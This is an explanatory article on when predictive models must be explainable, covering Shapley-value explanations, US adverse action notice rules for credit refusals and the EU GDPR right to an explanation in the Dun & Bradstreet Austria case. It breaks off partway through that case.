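# When a model must be explainable: regulation, scientific findings and the cost in accuracy

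## Who needs an explanation of a model, and of what

A predictive model is a formula that turns facts about a case, called features, into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a tumour will respond to a drug. People fit the formula to past cases with known outcomes, then apply it to new ones. Often a good estimate is enough, but some uses also need an explanation, because a law entitles a person to reasons or because the explanation is itself the result, as when biologists fit a model to find out which genes drive a disease. The need for an explanation can limit the choice of model, and the models that remain may predict less well.

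*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two such uses. In the first, a lender uses logistic regression to predict default and rejects some applicants. In the second, researchers use a model called the Lasso to rank 1,000 genes by the relevance of their activity to a drug response in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The drug response was simulated so that the researchers knew the right answer.

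Both models multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, and the Lasso differs mainly in setting many of the weights to exactly zero. But their users want different things. A refused applicant wants to know what the bank's model did with her application and what she would have to change, and the answer must describe that model even if it is a bad one. The biologists want a list of genes worth testing in the laboratory. They have no interest in their particular Lasso, since many other models might fit the same measurements equally well.

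### Three people who ask

An invented credit score illustrates the differences. A higher score means higher risk, and one rule adds 40 points for an applicant who both runs her credit cards close to their limits and has a short credit history. Neither high card use nor a short history adds points on its own. An effect that features have only in combination is called an interaction.

Take an applicant with both marks, whom the bank refuses because of those 40 points. She is the person affected, and she asks why the bank decided as it did. In the United States the law obliges the lender to give her specific reasons. Usually she wants a remedy as well: Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine an applicant wondering whether a higher income would be enough to get the loan. Under the invented score, the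 useful answer is that paying down her cards would remove all 40 points. (So would a longer history, but for that she can only wait.)

An answer of this kind, which describes a nearby case with a different outcome, is called a counterfactual explanation, and people can easily read too much into it. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank advises a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account to build the balance up to $14,000. She will assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. With a complicated model, either assumption could be false, and she can't tell from the explanation alone.

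A supervisor, at a banking regulator or in the bank's own risk department, asks whether anyone should rely on the model. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for explanation methods, lists the developer separately, as someone who inspects data quality or model structure, but a developer looking for faults is asking much the same question. Explaining one refusal does little to answer it. The supervisor needs to know how the 40-point rule treats applicants in general, and whether a short history indicates risk or only that the applicant is young.

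Lipton (2016) thinks people demand an interpretation when a model's score on test data leaves out something they care about. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and so fewer of them died. If hospitals had then used the model to decide whom to treat first, they would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern. No test on the old data would have exposed this fault, because the model's predictions were correct for those patients.

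A scientist wants to know what is true of the world, such as whether people with both marks really default more often, whatever score a bank uses. A genetic counterpart is whether two mutations that are harmless singly are harmful together. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, separated two goals in analysing data, predicting future outcomes and extracting information about how nature connects inputs to outcomes. He also warned that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, and may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it badly.

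Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe two attitudes toward a model. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against facts or norms she already has. A scientist trusts the model and hopes to learn from it, which is reasonable only after several rounds of auditing. Even then she learns only about associations, and showing that a gene causes a disease takes further assumptions or an experiment. Freiesleben and colleagues complain that research on interpretability often conflates the two goals. The complaint seems fair, and the confusion arises partly because "explanation" can mean an account of how a model works or of how the world works. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, has to specify that she means the model.

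Many models are used without anyone asking for an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the examples of postcode sorting, ad servers and aircraft collision avoidance. They argue that a system can do without explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if it has been studied and tested so thoroughly that people trust it despite its imperfections. Only the second condition can excuse collision avoidance, because its mistakes can kill people, whereas a misread postcode just delays a letter. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that an engineer who has to debug the sorting machine does need an explanation, even if the people who post the letters do not. The need for an explanation therefore depends more on who has a question about the model than on the type of application.

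### Linear models, black boxes and post hoc explanations

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. Logistic regression does the same, then converts the sum into a probability. In a non-linear model, a feature's effect can vary with its own value, as when a tenth late payment counts for less than the first, or with the values of other features, as in the 40-point rule.

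No linear model can reproduce that rule. Suppose a model has a starting value *b*, a weight *c* for high card use and a weight *h* for a short history. An applicant with neither must get 0 points, so *b* = 0. An applicant with only high card use must also get 0, so *b* + *c* = 0 and therefore *c* = 0. Likewise, an applicant with only a short history must get 0, so *h* = 0. An applicant with both then gets *b* + *c* + *h* = 0 points, when she should get 40.

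If all four cases count equally, and closeness means the smallest sum of squared errors, the closest linear model has *b* = −10 and *c* = *h* = 20. It is wrong by 10 points every time:

| Card use | Credit history | Points under the rule | Points from the closest linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Long | 0 | −10 |
| High | Long | 0 | 10 |
| Low | Short | 0 | 10 |
| High | Short | 40 | 30 |

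Allowing each feature's effect to be non-linear does not help. Günther and colleagues call a model additive if it is a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature, and when the feature is a yes or a no, such a function still amounts to a weight. Adding a third feature, "both marks at once", with a weight of 40 does help, but somebody has to think of it, and 1,000 genes form 499,500 pairs. Non-linear methods such as boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, or neural networks are appealing because they can find combinations that nobody listed in advance.

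A non-linear model can still be comprehensible. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its own calculation, and anyone can follow the 40-point rule, which checks the card use and the history and adds 40 if both marks are there. A small decision tree works the same way. Rudin calls a model a black box if its calculation is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. By that definition, even the 40-point rule is a black box if the bank keeps it secret.

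Linear models can be hard to follow. Lipton writes that nobody can work through a linear model that has enough features, and that the weights can mislead even when there are few features. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age or infancy. Lenders have still favoured linear models. FICO, the US credit-scoring company, trained its credit models with logistic regression and, according to Lipton, gave interpretability as a reason.

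An example in Freiesleben and colleagues makes the attraction plain. They predict the mathematics grades of pupils in Portugal, on a scale of 0 to 20. A linear model with one feature has a weight of 0.77, which means that one more point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 of a point more in mathematics. A neural network cuts the mean squared error on test data from 16.0 to 8.9, and none of its weights has a reading of that sort. A high value for one of them might raise the predicted grade, lower it or do nothing, depending on all the others. (The network also used every available feature where the linear model used one, so the figures do not show how much of the gain came from non-linearity.)

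Someone who wants both the network's accuracy and an explanation can use a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a second method produces after the model is built. Rudin objects that such an account can never be completely faithful, since a completely faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. She prefers building interpretable models from the start and disputes the common belief that this reduces accuracy. Her objection is strongest when the explanation is a simplified copy used in place of the whole model, and weaker when it answers one narrow question. For example, "With low card use your score would be 40 points lower" is exactly true even though it leaves out almost everything about the bank's model.

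Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global one covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate the local kind with the reason for rejecting a particular loan application, and the global kind with a scientist's search for the features that govern how galaxies form. People in the same field can need different kinds. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a farmer deciding when to plant may need an explanation of one forecast, while a government body setting water policy may need a view of the entire model. For the invented score, "your cards and your short history together added 40 points" is a local explanation. A supervisor needs a global one, such as "the model adds 40 points for everybody with both marks and for nobody else".

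### Splitting the 40 points

One of the leading ways to divide the 40 points between card use and the short history comes from game theory. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) has players join a group in random order and gives each player the average amount by which their arrival raises what the group can win. In one of his examples, one player owns a left glove and another owns a right glove. A pair is worth $1 and a single glove is worth nothing, so whoever arrives last adds the full $1. Each player is last half the time, so each gets 50 cents.

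To apply this to a model, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the general formula for the Shapley value of a feature *i*, which in slightly different notation is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before *i*. The second is the change in the model's output when feature *i* is added to S.

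A model cannot usually run with a feature missing, so an absent feature needs a substitute value. In the version that Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley, the value comes from a comparison case. Let that be an applicant with neither mark. Then v is 0 for the empty set, 0 for card use alone, 0 for the short history alone and 40 for both. For card use, S can be the empty set, with a first bracket of 0! × 1! / 2! = ½, or it can contain the short history, with a first bracket of 1! × 0! / 2! = ½. So:

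φ(card use) = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (40 − 0) = 20

The short history gets 20 by the same steps, and the two values add up to the full 40.

This split is easy to misread. An applicant who hears that card use accounts for 20 points will expect to win back 20 by paying off her cards, when she would win back 40. Günther and colleagues make the general point that each feature's Shapley value matches the effect of changing that feature if the model is additive, but not if features interact. The scientist cannot tell from the split whether the model contains any interaction, because a model that simply subtracts 20 points for high card use and another 20 for a short history yields the same two numbers for this applicant.

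The split also depends on the comparison case. If the applicant is compared with one who has an equally short history but low card use, card use gets all 40 points and the history gets none. The documentation of SHAP, a widely used software package for computing Shapley values, includes a rule of the same form but uses the average output as the comparison. Scaled to 40 points, and with the four kinds of applicant equally common, the average is 10, and each feature gets 15 of the remaining 30. SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function* uses a simulated shipwreck that all the women and children survive and no man does. For a young boy who survived, the package gives his youth 0.385 and his sex −0.145 when the comparison is all passengers. When he is compared only with those who died, his youth gets 1 and his sex 0.

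Both answers are correct, but to different questions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey such methods and conclude that all of them rest on assumptions, which anyone reporting a result should state with it. Other versions of the Shapley value differ in how they treat correlated features, and this matters in opposite ways for loans and genes. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, are harsher, arguing that methods for finding the "important" features give such different results that they cannot all be capturing the same idea of importance. A counterfactual explanation at least answers a question that an applicant could have asked in her own words.

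### Measuring accuracy

Measuring how much accuracy is lost by requiring an explanation means comparing models on data that was not used to fit them, because a flexible enough model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still predict badly. When Breiman worked as a consultant on ozone forecasts for Los Angeles, he had seven years of weather and pollution readings and used five for fitting and two for testing. The project failed because the forecasts produced too many false alarms. In another project he fitted a decision tree to 25,000 chemical compounds and held out 5,000, and the tree predicted with 95% accuracy whether a compound contained chlorine. For yes-or-no outcomes, a common measure is the AUC, which in lending is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with a tie counting as half.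 Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.772 for a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. This means that in about 77 of 100 random pairs of one person who died and one who survived, the person who died had the higher predicted risk.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common, and half of those with both marks default, as does one in ten of the others. The 40-point rule and the linear model in the table then both have an AUC of 0.73, although the linear model is wrong by 10 points in every case. It still ranks the applicants with both marks highest, and the distinctions it wrongly draws among the rest put as many pairs in the right order as in the wrong one. With a suitable cut-off, the bank would refuse the same people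 under either model. But its reasons under the linear model would be wrong, because the weights imply that high card use raises the risk by itself, and in this population it does not. If the risky applicants were instead those with exactly one of the two marks, every linear model in those two features would have an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

Ruling out non-linear models can thus reduce accuracy a great deal or not at all, depending on the interactions in the data. Whether anyone has to rule them out depends on what exactly the law requires a lender to explain, or what a biologist needs to learn, and on whether a non-linear model with a post hoc explanation can provide it.

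## A refused loan in the United States: giving the specific reasons

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1976, long before any of them used machine learning. Congress imposed the duty that year by amending the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending. Regulation B puts the Act into effect. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the regulation and publishes an official interpretation of it. A lender that turns down an application, closes an account or worsens its terms must send the customer an adverse action notice.

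Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. It also wanted refused applicants to learn where they fell short and to be able to correct errors in their records, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) recount in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Much of the difficulty with complex models arises because a list of reasons can deter discrimination without helping applicants in either of these ways.

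### What a notice must contain

A lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses the loan, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the notice to either state the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. The statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the decision. Saying that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

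The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A factor can be one feature or a group of related ones. If the age of a car counted against the applicant, the notice must say so, even if she can't see how it relates to her creditworthiness. A lender that automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as the reason. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, but a lender may not simply tick the closest one. If it counts references from banks and ignores those from finance companies, it must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

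The lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It also need not reveal its formula or tell the applicant what would get her approved. For the applicant with the hypothetical 40-point penalty, a notice listing "card use" and "length of credit history" would apparently be enough. The lender would not have to mention that the two count only in combination, or that paying down her cards would remove the whole penalty.

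The lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, yet the interpretation discourages giving more than four reasons. These requirements are hard to reconcile, though the problem is minor on a scorecard with ten factors. When a model has hundreds of features, the choice of which reasons to disclose depends almost entirely on what "principal" means, and the regulation has no formula for deciding that. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), warn that supplying a formula risks "a misleading degree of specificity where there is ambiguity".

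A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when the lender has used outside information, usually a credit report. The lender must disclose that it did so. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain only the score, which may be just one of the things the lender considered. The CFPB does not accept them as a substitute for the reasons that ECOA requires. Mentioning the credit report is not enough either. If the lender refused the applicant because of missed payments recorded there, the notice must name the missed payments. An applicant can therefore receive two lists of reasons in one letter, one for the score and one for the refusal, drawn from two different models.

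### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

For lenders that use a scoring system, the interpretation gives two example methods for choosing which reasons to give. The first is to identify "the factors for which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average ..." of "applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score". The second uses the averages of all applicants instead. A lender may use any other method whose results are "substantially similar to either of these methods".

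The two can differ. In an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 190, more points mean lower risk (the reverse of the earlier example). The applicant scores 145, so the lender refuses her.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just pass | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 75 | 15 | 90 | 30 |
| Card use | 20 | 55 | 35 | 45 | 25 |
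| Length of history | 35 | 40 | 5 | 38 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 30 | 28 | −2 | 29 | −1 |
| Total | 145 | 198 | 53 | 202 | 57 |

The first method ranks card use as the main reason, with a shortfall of 35 points, and the second ranks payment history as the main reason, with 30. In this example, people who just pass have mediocre payment records, so hers is not much worse than theirs. Compared with all applicants, most of whom pay on time, her payment record is her weakest point. If the lender gives three reasons, both methods produce the same three in a different order, but if it gives only one, they produce different notices, and both are lawful.

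She is 45 points short of getting the loan and would need to act on both top reasons. Raising her card-use points to the average of those who just pass would add 35, and doing the same for payment history would add 15.

Some lenders use a third benchmark, the highest score available on each factor. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit research organisation FinRegLab wrote with a working group of banks, mentions this practice. Its advantage is that the reasons stay the same when the lender moves its pass mark. But suppose the scorecard offers at most 100 points for payment history, 65 for card use, 90 for length of history and 40 for inquiries. The applicant then falls short by 40, 45, 55 and 10 points, so length of history becomes the first reason, although it barely matters under either official method. It seems doubtful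 that such a result is "substantially similar".

On a scorecard that only adds points, these shortfalls are also the factors' Shapley values if the comparison case has the average number of points on every factor. Lenders could therefore extend the procedure to models that don't assign points.

### Reasons from boosted trees

XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting boosted trees, can build thousands of small trees. Each tree corrects the errors of those before it, and one feature may appear in many trees. Some lenders at first fitted a linear model to the trees' predictions and took their reasons for refusing a loan from that model. FinRegLab reports wide agreement that this method is too inaccurate for adverse action notices. Lenders increasingly use Shapley values instead, calculated from the trees.

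The lender first chooses a reference group to compare the applicant with. Many SHAP routines default to a random sample of the model's training data. Many lenders instead use a sample of approved applicants, because they have to explain in the notice why this applicant was refused when others were not. Some prefer to use all applicants.

For each refused applicant, the software then calculates how much each feature contributed to the gap between her score and that of the reference group. Lenders with XGBoost models often use a version of SHAP made for trees, because research has found it more accurate for these models than the faster default methods. Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a simpler variant in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). They use Baseline Shapley to compare the applicant with a single approved profile,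 which requires only running the model on mixtures of the two profiles.

Next, the lender groups related features. FinRegLab gives an example of an applicant with these eight largest contributions:

| Feature | Her value | Shapley value | Reason on the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments on bank cards, last 30 days | 2 | 0.20 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Missed payments on store cards, last 30 days | 1 | 0.20 | Recent card delinquencies |
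| Missed payments on bank cards, last 90 days | 6 | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Missed payments on store cards, last 90 days | 3 | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Share of credit limits in use today | 101% | 0.10 | Credit use too high |
| Average share in use, last six months | 99% | 0.10 | Credit use too high |
| Total unsecured debt | $124,058 | 0.10 | Unsecured balances too high |
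| Bankruptcies in the last five years | 1 | 0.10 | Recent bankruptcies |

Without grouping, all four reasons on the notice would be about missed card payments, and the notice would leave out her bankruptcy and her cards being over the limit. Shapley values can be added together, so the lender sums them within each group. The totals are 0.70 for delinquencies, 0.20 for credit use and 0.10 each for balances and bankruptcies, and the notice lists these four reasons in that order. Nair and colleagues instead group the features first, then switch all the features in a group from the reference profile to the applicant's values together. This can give different totals if the features interact.

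Rewording a reason to make it clearer can introduce errors. Some lenders replace "high credit utilization" with "You are using too much of your available credit", which is easier to understand but also tells applicants that their use is too high rather than too low. Models often learn that borrowers who use a moderate share of their credit default least, and that those who use very little default more often. The reworded reason is false for an applicant whose use is too low. To avoid this error, the lender can split the feature into two, constrain the model so that predicted risk can only rise with use, or, as the regulation allows, leave the direction out of the stated reason.

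Before relying on the system, the lender can test it by taking a refused applicant, replacing all the features behind one reason with those of a randomly chosen good applicant, and scoring her again. The score should improve and the reason should fall in rank. In FinRegLab's example, removing the missed payments eliminates the delinquency reason. It also raises the contribution of credit use from 0.20 to 0.23, although her credit use has not changed. In a purely additive model with a fixed reference group, that contribution would have stayed at 0.20.

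### Interactions, groups and reference points

That small change is a sign of interaction, and larger interactions can keep a useful reason off the notice. Shanklin and colleagues give an example measured in log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up its terms. A short credit history and high card use together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, though neither has an effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Baseline Shapley divides the joint effect equally, giving 2 each to credit history and card use. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists missed payments and inquiries, and omits both credit history and card use.

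Yet correcting the card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the factors named. If the credit bureau had recorded her card use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it. An alternative is to rank each factor by the effect of changing it alone, which puts card use and history first. But if a model adds a single penalty when an applicant has either of two marks, and she has both, removing one leaves the penalty in place. This ranking would therefore give both marks zero weight, while Shapley values would assign half the penalty to each.

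Neither ranking is right in both cases, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal text does not settle which to use. Lenders must disclose the actual principal reasons, which limits what they can report but does not determine how to count joint effects. A notice that directs an applicant away from the change that would help her most seems a poor way to help people find errors, even if it is lawful.

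Correlated features cause a different problem. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) notes that a logistic model may attribute a refusal to past mortgage delinquency, while a more complex model divides the same influence among delinquencies of 30, 60 and 90 days. Each share is small, so a less important factor can outrank them all. Grouping related features fixes this, but the ranking then depends on how the lender defines the groups. If the lender in FinRegLab's example had separated bank cards from store cards, each group would have totaled 0.35 and taken one of the four places on the notice, displacing either the unsecured balances or the bankruptcy. FinRegLab adds that correlation alone does not justify putting features in the same group.

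The choice of reference group can reverse the order of reasons, as it did on the scorecard. In their example, Nair and colleagues compare the refused applicant with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every feature, though their method allows others. This comparison emphasises how she differs from excellent customers, when she may only need to match barely acceptable ones. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the line between approval and refusal, partly because the first of the two official methods uses applicants who just passed. Their argument is convincing for the applicant's purposes, but the second official method is equally valid in law and is unrelated to that line.

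### Testing the explanation tools

Blattner and colleagues, a team from FinRegLab and Stanford, used real credit records to test whether these tools identify the right features. They built models on the records of about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012, to predict serious card delinquency, a card debt write-off or bankruptcy within two years. Two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 features selected with the Lasso. Two complex ones, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, used all 652. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.871 and the logistic regression 0.820, but the gap can't all be attributed to non-linearity because XGBoost also used more features.

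The team then drew 3,000 applicants whose predicted chance of default under the XGBoost model was more than 10%, and treated them as refused. Five technology companies named four features behind each refusal, and the team did the same with four open-source methods. Most of the nine sets of explanations used SHAP, and the rest used LIME, which fits a small linear model to the complex model's predictions for cases similar to the applicant's.

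The researchers ran two main tests. In the first, they looked for the applicant most similar to the refused one on the four named features and checked whether the model would approve that person. If the four features account for the refusal, the model should rarely approve the similar applicant. In the second, they changed the four features in the refused applicant's favour and recorded how far her predicted risk fell and whether the model would now approve her. They repeated both tests with four random features.

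| Model | How the four features were chosen | Similar applicants approved | Change in predicted risk, in percentage points | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | SHAP, largest values against the applicant | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| Complex | LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Complex | At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic | SHAP, largest values against the applicant | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| Logistic | LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
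| Logistic | At random | 27% | +1 | 2% |

SHAP did well on the complex models, while LIME was not much better than chance. Changing the features LIME identified even raised the predicted risk slightly on average. LIME did better than SHAP on the logistic model in the second test, perhaps because a local linear approximation suits a nearly linear model.

Two of the SHAP entries ranked features by absolute value, ignoring whether each feature had counted for or against the applicant. They did worse on the complex models than the four that kept the sign, probably because a feature that strongly helped the applicant has a large absolute value and can end up listed as a reason for refusing her.

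Even in the best results, which came from using SHAP on the complex models, improving all four features given as reasons left 87% of the refusals in place. Some applicants were far from the approval threshold, and changing four features has a limited effect in a model with hundreds. Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to find each applicant a realistic route to approval within a year, which the law does not require. For the complex models, a few changes were often not enough unless they were implausibly large. The researchers caution against taking this as an argument for simple models, because simple models leave out many of the ways a person could become a better credit risk.

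The tests have a serious limitation because nobody knew the true principal reasons. If the features a tool chooses have more effect than random ones, they are relevant, but they may not be the four that mattered most. Comparing them with closely correlated features is a stronger test. In the second test, the features chosen by signed SHAP values always had more effect on the complex models than their nearest correlates, while those chosen by LIME did so only a little more than half the time. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide some feature names, so nobody could translate the results into the reasons an applicant would read. The tests therefore did not cover how lenders group and word the reasons, where they have the most discretion.

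### The law since the CFPB withdrew its guidance

In circular 2022-03, issued in 2022, the CFPB confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. It also reminded lenders to validate any method that explains such an algorithm by approximation. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms. On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents on many subjects.

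The notice of withdrawal, in the Federal Register (2025), contains no criticism of either circular. The bureau explained that it would now issue guidance only where the guidance was necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance. It also cited cuts to its own enforcement and said that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It left open the possibility of reissuing some of the withdrawn documents. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which supports consumers' lawyers, points out that the statutes, Regulation B and the official interpretation did not change. It advises lawyers to keep using the circulars' reasoning, which was always more valuable in court than their status. Courts still occasionally cite an older federal commentary on the FCRA that a different agency withdrew in 2011.

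The surviving text still covers much of what the withdrawn circulars did. The interpretation requires lenders to give the factors actually scored, whatever scoring system they use, and Appendix C forbids them from ticking the closest reason on the form when the actual reason isn't listed. The circulars also stated explicitly that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons, and reminded lenders to check approximate methods of explaining a model's decisions. Those two points are no longer in the guidance.

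A rule amending Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. Its main changes are listed in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley. The rule removes the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be illegal because it disadvantaged a protected group more than others. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts credit programmes reserved for particular groups. These changes don't concern the reasons for a refusal, and Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule left the notice requirements in place. The notice may matter more now, because a claim under ECOA must be based on intentional discrimination and the stated reasons are among the little evidence an applicant receives.

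Enforcement is less certain. The CFPB has said that it will limit its enforcement to what statute requires, but other federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the banking regulators, have overlapping powers. State attorneys general can also bring cases under the federal law that created the CFPB. Cooley notes that state fair lending laws and the federal Fair Housing Act may still allow claims based on a policy's effects.

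### Scorecards against post hoc explanations

Companies that sell machine-learning models to lenders argue that complex models are more accurate and fairer, and that the problem of explaining them is manageable. Zest AI's *So, you've made a credit decision… Can you explain it?* (2024), for example, describes machine learning as the most accurate way to assess borrowers and the most effective way to treat them fairly. A vendor's word is weak evidence, but tests by Blattner and colleagues, in which Zest AI and six other companies took part, support part of the argument. In those tests, SHAP, used properly, identified relevant features in complex models about as reliably as in a logistic regression. Machine learning may also benefit people whom scorecards serve badly. FinRegLab reports that about one US adult in eight had too little credit history in 2020 for the most common scores, and it expects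 machine learning and new kinds of data to help lenders assess such applicants.

Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations has limited force here, because Shapley values are computed from the lender's actual model and the law requires only a few factors. A better argument for scorecards is that they have no interactions between features unless someone builds them in. If card use lowers an applicant's score by 35 points, restoring it to the reference level raises her score by exactly 35 points, whatever else is in her file. Both she and an examiner can check the sum. When features interact, the effect of changing one factor can depend on the others, so a single number per factor can't guarantee how much her score would rise.

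Scorecards also have weaknesses, which people tend to overlook because scorecards are familiar. The order of the reasons depends on the reference group, as in the example with a pass mark of 190, and lenders often group features for logistic models too. Developers also discard many correlated features before fitting such a model. FinRegLab gives the example of four measures of an applicant's highest credit limit, and says developers might keep two without really knowing what risk each one captures, and seldom record why they dropped the rest. The notice will then accurately list features that were kept, although the discarded ones might have described the applicant's problem better. In *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), FinRegLab reported that people in the industry still disagreed about whether post hoc methods provide information as good as a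 traditional model's.

Regulation B requires accurate and specific reasons. A lender with boosted trees can supply them if it keeps the signs of its Shapley values and can defend its reference group and categories, so the regulation does not settle the disagreement in favour of scorecards. The main advantage of a scorecard is that the lender can use it to tell an applicant how much a change would raise her score, which the law does not require. Most lenders combine the approaches by restricting what their models can learn and then applying post hoc tools to the trained models. For example, a lender can require that predicted risk never falls as card use rises. An applicant given the reason "card use too high" then can't raise her predicted risk by paying down her cards, but she still can't tell whether doing so would gain her 20 points or 40.

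## A credit score in the European Union: explaining an automated decision

An applicant refused credit in the European Union gets her right to an explanation mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to almost any organisation that handles personal data, including phone companies as well as banks. It lets the applicant ask how a company used her data to reach its decision, whereas a US lender has to name its principal reasons for a refusal. The company normally has a month to answer her request.

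Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and, after an automated decision of this kind, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears in the preamble, which is not binding by itself, but in neither article, and for years lawyers disputed whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation.

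### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law when national courts ask it to, settled that dispute in February 2025. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns a woman known only as CK. A mobile operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough.

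CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency sued, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had. It had given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court held that she could not tell from this how the agency had arrived at the score. She then sought to enforce the judgment, but Vienna's city council decided that the agency had done its duty, although it had told her nothing new since the judgment.

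CK went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to help determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert thought she should receive at least the personal data used in the score (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this, the expert thought the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

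The information CK had received showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment had rated her too great a risk for payments of €10 a month. The court therefore asked the CJEU how much an explanation must contain to be "meaningful", and whether the recipient must be able to verify it.

### What the applicant must be able to understand

The CJEU began with the wording of the GDPR, which varies between languages. The Dutch version requires useful information, the Romanian relevant information and the Polish important information, and the court treated these meanings as complementary. It gave more weight to the purpose of the right. Nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so the information must be good enough for her to use her rights under article 22. The court concluded that article 15 gives her "a genuine right to an explanation"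 of both how the mechanism works and its result in her case. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language.

A company does not meet this standard by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. If CK had received a logistic regression with 44 weights, she could have recomputed her score but might still not have known what to dispute. The company also can't refuse on the grounds that its model is too complicated to explain. Whatever the model, she must be able to understand which of her data it used.

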